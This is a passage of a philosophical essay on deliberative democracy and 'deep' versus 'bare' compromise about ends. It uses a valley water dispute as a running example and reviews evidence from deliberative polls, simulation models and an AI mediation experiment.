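Others would use the new values, since they belong to the people who will live beside the pond. But a company that hypnotised both sides into loving ponds could offer the same defence. To rule out such cases, some philosophers count only the preferences a person would have after thinking clearly with the relevant information. This seems right about hypnosis, but it requires a standard of good reasoning that does not depend on the conclusions reached.

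A more cautious view is that people are better off only if they are better off by both their old values and their new ones. The pond beats deadlock by 4 to 0 on the old values and 8 to 0 on the new, so if the dispute would otherwise have gone to court, the talks clearly helped. This view does not rank the pond against the coin toss. Sen's point that a sensible chooser can manage without a complete ranking makes this gap easier to accept, though the two sides may still want to know whether they did well.

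An official could also ignore preferences and check whether the fish are breeding and the farmers' kitchens are dry. Many economists would resist this out of respect for people's own judgement, an ideal that Thoma (2020) calls anti-paternalist. But that ideal does not determine whether the official should consult the farmers in March or in June.

The old values included more than the old number, though. The members who valued the pond at 4 in March were already proud of having removed the weir. They can defend the pond to their earlier selves by appealing to something they already believed, which the hypnotist's victims could not do. The member who voted against removing the weir cannot use this defence. If she now values the pond at 8 like the others, she needs some other reason to think she has done better than the coin toss.

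## Reasoning with others and compromise about ends

The river group could have worked out what it meant by a living river without the farmers, because the case of the weir concerned only the members and their own past, but a decision about a pond involves the farmers too. In *Selected works in Political Philosophy*, Richardson summarizes his book *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) as arguing that citizens must reach reasonable compromises through fair deliberation that aims at the truth. Some of that deliberation is about ends, so people have to specify their ends together.

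### Intending something together

Two strangers who walk to the station along the same road each intend to get there. If two friends agree to walk there together, each also intends the other to get there, and will wait if the other stops to tie a shoelace. Philosophers call the friends' intention a joint or shared intention.

Crocker, in *Tolerance and Deliberative Democracy*, thinks collective choice should be about joint intentions. Members of a group propose goals as well as policies, criticise one another's reasons, and work out what they will try to do together. A rule for combining preferences does not require joint intentions, because each citizen can form her preferences in private and then report them.

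Suppose the farmers and the river group agree to dig the pond so that the valley will be secure and the river will live. Each side now intends the pond to work for both. If the pump jams, a member of the river group who is good with engines will help mend it, and a farmer who finds trout stuck in the intake will free them. But the two sides share only part of what they intend. The farmers also hope for more milk and the river group hopes for otters, and neither has taken on the other's hopes.

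They have to go on specifying their shared end as they carry out the plan. For instance, they must decide whether to pump in a January with hardly any rain, and their answer clarifies what they meant by a living river. They may not all agree. According to Klosko, Richardson thought consensus desirable but impossible on contentious issues, which people have to settle by voting. A farmer who loses the vote about dry Januaries can still intend to do his part in carrying out the valley's decision.

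Officials such as the valley's water board settle many of these details. Richardson followed the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who held that power is arbitrary unless those who hold it must follow the public's welfare and outlook rather than their own. He concluded that officials who make rules with the force of law have arbitrary power unless citizens can take part through fair procedures. American law already allows some participation. Since 1946, agencies have had to publish draft rules and accept comments, and a 1990 law lets groups that a rule would affect help draft it. Richardson wanted citizens to help settle the aims of a rule too. The water board, for example, would have to ask people what counts as a secure valley as well as where to put the pump.

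### Deep and bare compromise

Richardson distinguished two ways people who disagree about ends can agree on a policy. In a bare compromise, they change which policy they support but keep their ends. In a deep compromise, they also change their ends, partly out of regard for one another, and the new ends help explain why they support the policy.

If the two sides had agreed to the pond in March, they would have made a bare compromise. Each side valued the pond at 4 and deadlock at 0, but the farmers would still have wanted every field dry all year, and the river group would still have wanted the river to flow undisturbed.

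By June the river group has dropped its wording about flow because it conflicted with the members' pride in removing the weir. So far they have only corrected themselves, not compromised. They still have to choose between two versions of a living river. The first requires that the creatures native to each stretch can breed, and the second also requires that no machinery stands on the banks. Suppose that both versions fit equally well with everything else the members care about. They choose the first because the farmers cannot fill a pond without a pump, and because the farmers are neighbours whose houses flood. The members still dislike the pump, so the pond is worth 8 to them rather than 10.

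The farmers make a similar change. They used to think of a secure valley as one where every field stays dry, and now they think of it as one where no house floods and no herd goes thirsty. They have their own reason for this, since their grandparents grazed the low meadows and simply moved the sheep for a week each winter. They also know what a dam would take from the river group. They have specified "a secure valley" in a new way and revised the end of keeping every field dry, which some of them will miss.

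This may no longer look like compromise. Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise*, requires a compromise to be voluntary, to involve concessions on both sides, and to leave some of the disagreement unresolved. If the buyer and seller of a flat come to agree on the correct price through discussion, they have nothing left to compromise about. The more people change their ends, the closer they come to this point. The two sides in the valley have not reached it, since each would still choose its own first option, worth 10, if the other side did not matter.

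A more serious worry is that regard for an opponent is the wrong kind of reason for changing one's mind. In one of Räikkä's examples, two doctors disagree about which of two medicines is better for a patient, so they agree to try one for three days and then the other for at least six. Neither doctor should come to think better of the other's medicine out of kindness. Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, similarly observes that if scientists changed their claims because they wanted to agree, we would have reason to doubt those claims.

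This is right about the medicines, and it would be right about the trout. If the members let the farmers' pleasantness persuade them that the fish would survive the pumping, they would be deceiving themselves. But when two versions of an end fit equally well, neither has the better support, so the members can properly choose between them out of regard for the farmers. That regard can't make a bad fit into a good one. A member who has thought hard and still believes that an undisturbed flow matters for its own sake should not give up that belief to be kind, but she can accept the pond as a bare compromise.

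### Bargains, truces and consensus

The minutes might record only that both sides agreed to a pond. To find out what sort of agreement they made, we can ask what each side changed, why it agreed, what it still disputes, and what it would do if it became stronger. The table compares deep compromise with a bargain of the kind Nash analysed, a modus vivendi and a full consensus. A modus vivendi is an arrangement that each party accepts only because it is better than conflict, given the present balance of power.

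| Agreement | What each side changes | Why it agrees | What it still disputes | What it does if it grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | The policy it supports | It gains more than it would without a deal | Which outcome is best, and the ends behind that | Keeps the deal if it keeps its word or a court enforces it |
| Modus vivendi | How it behaves for now | Conflict would currently cost it more | The same as in a bargain | Reopens the dispute |
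| Deep compromise | The policy it supports and some of its ends | Partly out of regard for the other side | Which outcome is best, but by a smaller margin | Has less to gain by reopening the dispute |
| Consensus | Its view of which outcome is best | It thinks the agreed outcome is best | Nothing about the policy | Has no wish to reopen the dispute |

Suppose the farmers win control of the valley council a year later. If they abandon the pond, they now have a 70% chance of getting the dam and a 30% chance of deadlock, a gamble worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to them. If the pond is still worth only 4 to them, they will abandon it unless they feel bound by their promise. If a deep compromise has made the pond worth 8 to them, they will keep it.

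But a deep compromise does not protect the river group completely. If the farmers' chance of getting the dam rose to 90%, abandoning the pond would be worth 9 to them. The change in ends has raised the chance needed to tempt them from just over 40% to just over 80%. Above that, the river group depends on the farmers' honesty or their continuing regard for their neighbours. Räikkä compares compromises to promises, which bind people even after the terms stop appealing to them. A farmer who sees it this way may value the dam at less than 10 if he has to break his word to get it.

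People can also keep all their ends and still give way for a moral reason. Zanetti (2011) uses "moral compromise" for cases in which someone settles for a course because the others involved could accept it, though she thinks it at best second-rate. According to *The limits of compromise* (Wendt 2024), a person reasoning this way first ranks the proposals on their merits, then considers moral reasons that arise because others disagree with her ranking, and finally ranks them again in light of both. In Zanetti's cases, the final ranking differs from the first, which stays the same. In a deep compromise, the first ranking can change too, or at least the distances between the options can, as when the pond rises from 4 to 8.

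Respect might be one of the reasons at the second step. In *Democratic Respect and Compromise*, the political theorist Christian Rostbøll argues that a compromise can give a policy more legitimacy than a majority decision alone, because compromising shows respect. He thinks of citizens as co-rulers, who should have some influence on the law even after losing an election. *Must We Compromise* (Blog of the APA, 2025) replies that this argument applies best to groups that rarely or never win, since parties that take turns in power already get many chances to shape the law. If the farmers will always outnumber the river group, respect gives them a stronger reason to compromise than it gives two parties that win alternate elections.

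Schweitzer (2014), in *Principled Compromise in Theorizing about Justice*, thinks philosophers have overlooked how much people's claims can change when they make concessions on principle. Her example is the American feminist Betty Friedan's attempt to intervene in the debate about adding an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution. Friedan asked for something close to a deep compromise, urging feminists and anti-feminists to stop trying to impose their views on each other and to modify their conceptions of justice. She met resistance, and the deadline for ratifying the amendment passed in 1982 without enough states in favour.

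### Disputes about compromise

Many philosophers have thought that values are harder to compromise than interests. Räikkä explains the difference by what each side expects of the other. Cecilia wants to go to church on Sunday mornings and Deborah wants to visit her sick mother, but they would also like to spend the time together. Neither has to think that everyone should do as she does. By contrast, someone who opposes euthanasia on principle has to think that its supporters are mistaken. If she doesn't, we may wonder how seriously she holds the principle.

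Räikkä considers three arguments that such conflicts are harder to settle. The first is that people can see an opponent's interest as a legitimate claim, but not a false opinion. He replies that people mostly compromise because they expect to gain by it, and that the gain can be moral. He adds that sellers also often believe their price is the correct one. The second argument is that giving way on a principle causes more regret, but a woman who loves her old house may find it just as painful to lower the price. The third is that people who compromise their principles risk their integrity and the respect of others. He replies that someone who wants to be known as a tough negotiator also risks her reputation when she gives way on money.

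These replies show that values don't have to be harder to compromise than interests. Whether they usually are is an empirical question, and Räikkä doubts that there is much research on it. Kant's example of two rulers who both want Milan, which Richardson mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Räikkä. The rulers have no deep disagreement about values, but neither will give up the city. The farmers and the river group disagree about more than the rulers do, but they have more room to specify what they want.

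Räikkä's replies apply less well to deep compromise. He says talented compromisers seldom change their minds, which is fine if they only have to agree on a policy. A seller can take less money for her house without thinking it is worth less. In a deep compromise, a person would have to change what she was trying to achieve, and that may well be harder when she thinks everyone ought to share her aim.

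Writers also dispute whether a fair compromise has to come from deliberation. On one view, a compromise is fair when the people with less at stake concede more. A retired man who dislikes the look of the pump should then give up more than a family whose kitchen floods. To judge what is at stake for others, people have to hear their reasons, and bargaining often favours whoever can most easily walk away. When deadlock left the river alone for some years, for example, Nash's solution gave the river group 7 and the farmers 3. Peter Jones and Ian O'Flynn claim only that deliberation makes a fair compromise more likely. That seems closer to the truth, since a mediator could ask each household in private what it stood to lose, and bargainers sometimes explain their reasons too. Deep compromise is more closely tied to deliberation, because people can hardly change their ends in response to one another's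 reasons if they never hear them.

None of this makes compromise better than the alternatives in every case. In *Compromise and Representative Government*, Kirshner (2018) calls compromise "the duct tape holding representative governments together", but is sceptical about giving it special status above bargaining and voting.

Some compromises are wrong however fairly people reach them. The philosopher Avishai Margalit called a compromise rotten if it helps to maintain an inhuman regime, or if one of the parties undermines morality itself. He thought the Munich agreement of 1938 was rotten mainly because Hitler signed it. But he did not think it would have been rotten for the Allies to accept Adolf Eichmann's offer, made on behalf of the SS, to spare a million Hungarian Jews in return for ten thousand trucks. Simon May held that people may not trade away racial equality for other values, though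 they may accept less of it for a time to have more of it later.

Wendt argues that these limits are ordinary moral limits, not specific to compromise. Suppose the farmers and the river group agreed to dump the soil from the pond on a hamlet downstream. This would be wrong because it would wreck people's homes, and equally wrong if everyone in the valley had wanted it from the start. Wendt adds that most such limits can be overridden when the consequences of respecting them are bad enough.

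His argument concerns the content of agreements, but deep compromise can also weaken a person's motivation to improve on them later. A campaigner for racial equality who accepts a weak law for now but keeps her ends will still think the law unjust and try to replace it. If she also adjusts her idea of equality to suit her opponents, she may stop trying. So when one side's ends are unjust, the other side has good reason to keep the compromise bare.

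### The moral community

In *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018), Richardson extended joint specification from citizens to the community of all persons, and from policies to morality itself. He used "articulation" as an engineer might, for a body whose parts can move somewhat independently. The Berkley Center's *Towards a Constructive Ethical Pragmatism* (2014), which previewed the book, places his view between those of realists who hold that no moral truth depends on human minds and relativists who hold that morality is constantly in flux. Richardson thought the moral community can add objective content to morality over time, but he allowed that morality may have a core that nobody created.

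One of his examples comes from medical research. Researchers may need a control group to find out whether a new treatment works, and that group could receive either an existing treatment or a placebo. In poor countries, this choice raised a problem that older principles did not settle. The norm that emerged prohibits placebos unless the aim is to test whether a relatively cheap treatment would be better for the local people than no treatment.

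Cruft sets out three stages in the making of such a norm. Suppose a miller downstream has a right to a fair share of the river, but nothing determines how much water that is in a dry winter. He and the farmers agree that the pump must stop whenever the stepping stones at the ford stand clear of the water. People in other valleys notice this solution and copy it. Eventually, people in general recognise it as a reasonable response to the problem. Richardson counted that broad and inclusive recognition as ratification by the moral community, which doesn't have to hold a meeting. He doubted that anyone can properly hand over her moral judgement to a group, so he limited the community's reasoning to ratifying conclusions that people already widely share.

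The process works only on questions that morality leaves open. Even if every farmer in the country agreed to poison millers' wells, and nobody objected, their agreement would not make it permissible, because morality already forbids it.

Cruft is sympathetic but asks why Richardson begins with rights. People may have duties they owe to nobody in particular, such as a duty not to destroy an uninhabited planet, and those can need specifying too. Another example could be a duty to respect nature, which would matter to the river group. Cruft thinks Richardson could add these duties without changing his theory much.

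It is also unclear whether later generations can undo what earlier ones ratified. Richardson said they could. But if the community only has the power to fill gaps, then once it has filled one, its successors have nothing left to fill. Cruft prefers this gap-filling version, while recognising that it lets past generations bind later ones permanently.

Cruft's main objection is that the miller and the farmers may not be exercising a power at all. If a woman trips and hurts herself in front of you, you acquire a duty to help her, but she has not used any power over you. Her fall has only triggered a duty you already had to help people in need. Someone who makes a promise, however, means to create a duty by promising. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Cruft takes this kind of intention to be essential to exercising such a power. Yet Richardson required the first two parties not to believe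 that their question is indeterminate, because he feared that this belief would make them stop trying conscientiously to get it right. They therefore think they are finding out what their duty already is, so they can hardly mean to create one by agreeing on the stepping stones.

Cruft suggests dropping the requirement. People can know that the choice is partly theirs and still make it carefully, and they often can't tell whether they are discovering a duty or making one. This seems right, and dropping the requirement does little harm to Richardson's theory. Even if the miller and the farmers realised that a mark on the bridge would do as well as the stones, they would still have to check that either left enough water to turn the wheel. The change also suits deep compromise, since the members of the river group could let regard for the farmers decide between two versions of their end only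 because they knew that both fitted equally well.

### Estlund's lottery

Estlund (2005), in *What's So Rickety*, asked what this reasoning is for if nobody expects it to lead to better decisions. Richardson believed that some political decisions are better than others, and that citizens should try to find the better ones. But he refused to base democracy's legitimacy on their success, which he thought would be a "rickety" support because voters can be selfish and demagogues can mislead them. He based legitimacy on the fairness of a procedure in which citizens aim at the truth. Estlund objected that if fairness is what counts, people could choose policies at random, which is as fair and takes much less effort.

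Richardson also considered what else might justify letting the people decide. We may respect a man's right to run his own life even when he is likely to make mistakes, because he is the one who will suffer for them. But if a majority cuts taxes until city schools fail, the children who suffer did not make that choice. Freedom from domination does not justify it either. On Pettit's account, democratic institutions prevent domination only if they are effective at promoting the common good, and Richardson did not want to rely on that.

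People in the valley could choose at random among the dam, the pond and no works. After the talks, such a draw is worth (10 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 6 to each side, while the pond is worth 8, so both sides have reason to prefer what they worked out together. Estlund could answer that this comparison uses values the talks produced to judge the talks. The reason also doesn't extend to a hamlet downstream, which took no part in the talks and may still flood.

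A defender of Richardson could appeal to respect, as Rostbøll does. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, but nothing anyone says affects the result. An employer who dismisses a worker owes her a hearing, even if he expects to learn nothing from it. Respect is a good reason to listen to people, but it doesn't show that they should make the decision. Estlund also doubted that citizens who expect to learn nothing from one another would have much reason to give weight to one another's opinions.

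Richardson would do better to accept part of what Estlund wants. Fuerstein argues that deliberation makes sense only if some of the possible agreements are better than others. Drivers who need a rule of the road gain by agreeing on either side, and would lose little by tossing a coin. People who argue about the death penalty think there is more to get right than reaching agreement. Fuerstein compares consensus to sleep, which people reach by aiming at something else. Deliberators should likewise aim at beliefs they have good reason to hold, and let agreement follow if possible.

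Richardson's account of ends implies the modest claim that deliberators don't have to be wise to do better than chance, as long as they notice and reject some bad answers. When the river group tested its wording against the weir and the trout, for example, it rejected versions that a lottery might have picked. But deliberators may fail to do even this, and Estlund (2011) conceded in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* that he had offered little defence of the claim that democracies tend to decide well.

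Estlund's lottery remains a fair way to choose between versions when deliberation can't settle which is better. The river group could have tossed a coin over the machinery clause without reasoning badly. But by choosing the version that left room for the pump, the members deliberately accommodated the farmers, which they could not have done by tossing a coin.

### Time and virtue

Klosko objects that deliberative democracy asks too much of citizens, which is partly a prediction that they won't do what it asks. Estlund's reply to Richardson's own pessimism applies here too. A standard that people are unlikely to meet may still be the right one, if they could meet it and it is not unreasonable to ask them to. But someone designing a water board needs to know what people will do. Klosko says that many citizens ignore administrative rule-making unless it affects them directly, and that those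 who do take part often just want to keep something out of their own neighborhood.

He also doubts that citizens ought to spend so much time on politics. Freedom from arbitrary officials is valuable, but so are other things that people would have to give up for it. Klosko adapts Oscar Wilde's joke to say that politics would take up too many evenings. Some philosophers think a life of political participation is superior to other lives, but in a free society many people reasonably disagree. A nurse who spends her evenings with her children instead of at water board meetings isn't choosing a worse life. Some people also have less time for politics than others. Crocker quotes Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen on people whose daily struggle for survival leaves little leisure for politics, and he follows Richardson in counting economic justice among the background conditions for fair deliberation.

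Richardson's practical proposals were moderate, as Klosko acknowledges. Representatives would do much of the deliberating, and citizens would join in where they could. In the valley, the river group might send three of its two hundred members to the talks. Those three would have made a deep compromise, but the plan would still be worth 4 to the other members, who would have at most a bare compromise.

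The delegates can explain the reasons to their members as well as the plan. Reminding them about the weir takes five minutes, and most of them were there when it came down. It will be harder to pass on the delegates' regard for the farmers to members who have never met one. The group could hold its next meeting in a farmhouse kitchen that flooded last winter, which would take each member one evening.

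Klosko thinks institutions matter much less than character. He says almost any institutions will work well if citizens have the qualities Richardson needs, and almost none will if they don't. One of those qualities is honesty, and Richardson himself notes that people in ideological disputes have incentives to misrepresent what they want. Still, Klosko probably separates institutions from character too sharply. A farmer who has to explain to his neighbours why he needs every field dry may behave better than if he could just send a form to the water board.

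## What has been observed when people deliberate

Since the 1990s, researchers have brought thousands of people together to discuss public questions and compared their answers before and after. Many people change their answers. A choice theorist can accept this, because most of the changes are compatible with fixed preferences over outcomes.

A farmer who switches from supporting the dam to supporting the pond may have learned that the pond holds more water than he thought, or he may never have considered a pond until someone proposed it. He may also still want the dam but say otherwise because the woman across the table has been kind to him. To find out whether his final ends have changed, a researcher would have to ask about them separately from the policies. She could ask him to compare a valley where every field stays dry with one where the houses stay dry but the low meadows flood for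 a week each winter. If she described both fully enough, no fact about ponds would affect his answer. She would ask him in private, ask again some months later, and compare his answers with those of farmers who read the same facts but never met the river group.

A person whose answer changes after deliberation may not have reasoned his way to the new one. It would help to know whether separate groups that hear the same reasons move in the same direction, and whether it matters who speaks first. If the groups moved the same way regardless of who spoke first, a theorist who takes preferences as fixed could still attribute the change to new information, but she would have fewer ordinary facts to support that explanation.

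### Majority cycles and single-peaked preferences

Much of the research asks a different question, which is whether discussion makes people's rankings easier to combine. The problem behind it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three members of the valley council rank the options like this:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
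| Ann | Dam | Pond | No works |
| Bashir | Pond | No works | Dam |
| Carol | No works | Dam | Pond |

Ann and Carol prefer the dam to the pond, Ann and Bashir prefer the pond to no works, and Bashir and Carol prefer no works to the dam. Whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would prefer something else. The chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the council first votes between the dam and the pond, the dam wins and then loses to no works. If it first votes between no works and the dam, no works wins and then loses to the pond. Arrow's theorem extends this difficulty well beyond majority voting.

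The options can be placed on a line according to how much they would change the valley, with no works at one end, the dam at the other and the pond in between. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if the person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Ann's and Bashir's rankings are single-peaked. Carol's is not, because she puts the dam above the pond although the pond is nearer to her favourite. Perhaps she thinks that if there has to be construction, it should at least end the floods.

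If Carol moved the pond above the dam, the cycle would disappear. The pond would beat the dam with Bashir's vote and hers, and beat no works with Ann's and Bashir's. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that one option always beats each of the others when an odd number of people have rankings that are single-peaked on the same line. If the voters are arranged by their favourites, the winner is the middle voter's favourite. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone whose favourite is the same or further left, who together make a majority. The same argument works for options to the left.

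The three councillors would still have three different favourites. Carol might also have changed her ranking only because she learned that the pond would do less damage than she had feared, so rankings can become single-peaked without anybody's ends changing.

### Deliberative polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion has this effect on real people, using nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups, with moderators who try not to steer them, and question panels of experts and policymakers. Then they answer the interview questions again.

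To measure how close a set of rankings comes to being single-peaked, List and his colleagues found the largest group of participants whose rankings were all single-peaked on one line. If that group has m members out of n participants, the measure is

S = m/n

For the three councillors, S is 2/3 before Carol changes her mind and 1 afterwards. The minimum value of S is 2/3 with three options and no ties, and 1/3 with four options.

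Across the thirteen issues, S rose by 0.101 on average, and it rose more on issues that had received less attention. On seven little-discussed issues, such as how Texas companies should generate electricity, the average rise was 0.141. The largest rise was in New Haven, Connecticut, where S went from 0.515 to 0.803 on the question of whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. On three moderately prominent issues, the average rise was 0.116. On the three most prominent issues, the Australian republic, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport, S fell by an average of 0.006. List and colleagues had expected a smaller effect on these issues because people had already discussed them at home and at work.

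After discussion, agreement on first choices increased on only four issues and fell slightly on average. People seem to have got clearer about what they disagreed about, and List and his colleagues use energy policy to illustrate how that could happen. Participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. They come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, and each picks a favourite point along it. This could happen without anyone caring more or less about clean air than before.

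People might also have copied the rankings of politicians they liked. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because S rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more about the issue at the end and by only 0.052 among those who knew less. An experiment in New Haven suggests that the briefing papers were not responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. In each group, rankings on revenue sharing became more single-peaked mostly while that group was discussing it. But participants were also learning facts from one another and from the experts then.

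Three of the Texas polls, each for a different electricity company, come closer to measuring ends because they asked participants to rank broad goals as well as policies. In all three, the goal that would beat every other in a majority vote changed over the weekend.

| Poll | Winning goal before | First choices for it, before and after | Winning goal after | First choices for it, before and after |
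|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | Using renewable resources | 83, then 37 | Avoiding dependence on any one resource | 34, then 104 |
| CPL | Using renewable resources | 94, then 58 | Maintaining environmental quality | 29, then 73 |
| WTU | Meeting everyone's basic electricity needs | 93, then 60 | Ensuring adequate supply now and in future | 34, then 76 |

These are large changes in groups of 216 to 232 people, but they are weak evidence that final ends changed, because the questionnaire did not ask which goals people wanted for their own sake. Hardly anyone wants a mixture of fuels for its own sake, so the SWEPCO participants had probably learned something about the risks of relying on a single fuel. The CPL participants may have wanted renewable energy for the sake of the environment all along, and ranked the environment higher once they had distinguished the two. The WTU result is harder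 to explain this way, since many people would count meeting everyone's basic needs as a final end, but the participants there might have concluded that a company short of electricity could not meet anyone's needs.

In the Australian poll, opinions moved a long way without rankings becoming more orderly. The number whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209 out of 343 participants, while S fell from 0.828 to 0.776. The rankings don't show whether the participants who switched had revised an end, such as popular control of the head of state, or had concluded that a directly elected president would be a rival to the prime minister.

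### Simulated discussions

Computer models can show whether rankings would become more orderly even if people gave no reasons. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members announce their rankings of three options in turn. After each announcement, every listener moves some way towards the ranking she has just heard. Discussion tended to bring the rankings closer to being single-plateaued, which is similar to being single-peaked but allows for ties. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences. Neither result depended on whether people came to see the options along a shared dimension.

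The listeners in this model choose the ranking that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from their own ranking and the speaker's. Suppose a farmer ranks the dam first, the pond second and no works third, hears the reverse ranking from the river group, and gives both rankings equal weight. If distance is measured by counting the pairs on which two rankings differ, three rankings are equally good compromises. He could become indifferent among all three options, put the pond first with the others tied, or put the pond last with the others tied. The model picks one of these at random, but a real farmer asked why he now put the pond last would need to give a reason.

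Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, used a version of the model to study who influences the result. In roughly 35% to 37% of simulations with groups of 26 or more, the final group ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's original ranking as to anyone else's. For people who neither spoke first nor had the greatest influence over others, the figure was about 8%. The first speaker has this advantage because everyone else moves towards her ranking before announcing their own, so the group has little chance of hearing what the tenth speaker, for example, originally thought.

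Rafiee Rad and his colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the exchange of reasons, but suspect that the first reasons people hear would also carry extra weight. Small groups, like those used in Deliberative Polls, might limit any one speaker's influence. For the dispute about ends, the models are mainly a warning that a group's rankings can become more orderly even when its members only move towards the views of whoever has just spoken.

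### Agreement about what is at stake

The political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek have argued that people who deliberate well can agree on what they disagree about, which they call meta-consensus. One form of it is agreement about which values are at stake. The farmers might come to accept that a living river is a legitimate thing to care about, and still rank it well below dry houses. This form of agreement is closer to Richardson's subject than single-peakedness is, because it concerns ends directly. People who regard each other's ends as legitimate may be readier to adjust their own, as a deep compromise requires. But they can accept that an end is legitimate without adopting it, so the same agreement could also support a bare compromise.

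Niemeyer and Dryzek also proposed comparing people in pairs. The more closely two people's values and beliefs match, the more they should tend to favour the same options. If two farmers both care most about dry houses and believe the same things about the pond, but only one supports it, at least one of them may not have thought the matter through. If pairs fit this pattern better after discussion, that suggests people have brought their choices into line with their ends, which a choice theorist would welcome too. The method is still more useful here than a poll about policies, because recording values separately from choices lets researchers check whether the values changed.

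Lorenz and Neumann cite evidence that discussion moderates views in some groups and polarises them in others, and that views usually move closer together on factual questions and much less on questions of value. The second finding favours the choice theorist, since we would expect it if people corrected their beliefs and kept their ends. But people could also revise their ends and move further apart. At a meeting without any farmers, members of the river group might hear ten arguments against the pump and none for it, and come away with a stricter idea of a living river. They would have changed an end after hearing reasons, even though those reasons were poorly selected.

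James Fishkin, a co-author of the study of Deliberative Polls and a leading advocate of them, argues that well-structured deliberation can reduce polarisation. *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (Fishkin, 2025) describes participants who meet as moral equals, exchange reasons and consider evidence. Random samples and balanced briefing papers make one-sided meetings less likely, so his claim is compatible with the evidence that other discussions polarise people. But his claim is about opinions, and two sides can move closer on a policy while their ends stay as far apart as before.

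### A language model as mediator

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for a group to agree on. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

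Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to sixteen. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the drafts that the group saw. The participants ranked these drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write new versions.

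In 75 groups of six, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. In later experiments without a human mediator, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked a draft more after working on it, Tessler and colleagues gave some participants revised statements from a version of the system that was not given the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower than statements that used the criticisms.

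Tessler and his colleagues also asked people for their positions before and after deliberating. They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the share who agreed with a proposal and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Groups became less divided after using the machine, but not after members only read one another's opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues, and bias in the system did not explain the shifts.

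This is better evidence than a show of hands in a village hall. People wrote privately, so they had less reason to please one another. No participant could influence the others by speaking first, though the machine's first draft may have had a similar effect. The shift in a common direction suggests that the content of the discussion mattered. But the questions were about policy, so someone who realised from a group statement that many sixteen-year-olds have jobs could change her mind about the voting age without changing any of her ends. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later assessment of the experiment, calls the effect "some amount of belief change", which is a reasonable description of what the researchers measured.

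Endorsing the same statement is even weaker evidence. Before the talks, both sides in the valley could have signed a statement calling for a plan that protects homes and respects the river, while each still valued the pond at 4. According to the same assessment, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. Much of the machine's success therefore comes from combining predicted preferences, which Richardson thought insufficient on its own. The assessment also found that the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give the minority extra weight.

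Later work has mostly asked whether people should use such systems and whether they would want to. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who think that software built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation. They share a concern that endorsement is too thin a measure, since people also need to trace and contest how a statement represents them. This matters for deep compromise, because a farmer can hardly change his ends out of regard for someone whose objection was lost in an anonymous draft. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join discussions that AI facilitated, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey indicates who might stay away, but it doesn't show how taking part affects people's ends.

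The Habermas Machine used versions of Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. Current models would probably write better statements, but researchers would still have to ask participants about their ends to learn whether the statements changed those ends.

### Discussion as bargaining

We can also model a discussion as a series of bargains between pairs of people, as Fain and colleagues did. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) adds the influence of the existing draft. In their example, a professor drafts rules for a research lab and students revise them two at a time. A student who wants much less supervision may ask for only a little less, because large changes take effort and could start a quarrel.

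Suppose a plan for the valley is a number from 0, for taking no water from the river, to 1, for taking as much as the dam would. The current draft is 0.2, and two farmers' ideals are 0.6 and 0.9. Each farmer asks for something between their ideal and the draft, and λ measures how strongly the draft influences the request. If λ is 0.5, they ask for the halfway points, 0.4 and 0.55. They then bargain as if these requests were what they want, and reach Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. The solution is 0.4, which is 0.2 closer to each request than the draft was, so the product is 0.04. At 0.45, the gains would be 0.15 and 0.25, and the product would fall to 0.0375. If one farmer had wanted less water than the draft and the other more, any change would have made one of them worse off, so the draft would have stayed as it was.

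In general, if the draft is Oₜ₋₁ and the two ideals are U and V, the next draft is

Oₜ = (1 − λ) × median(U, V, Oₜ₋₁) + λOₜ₋₁

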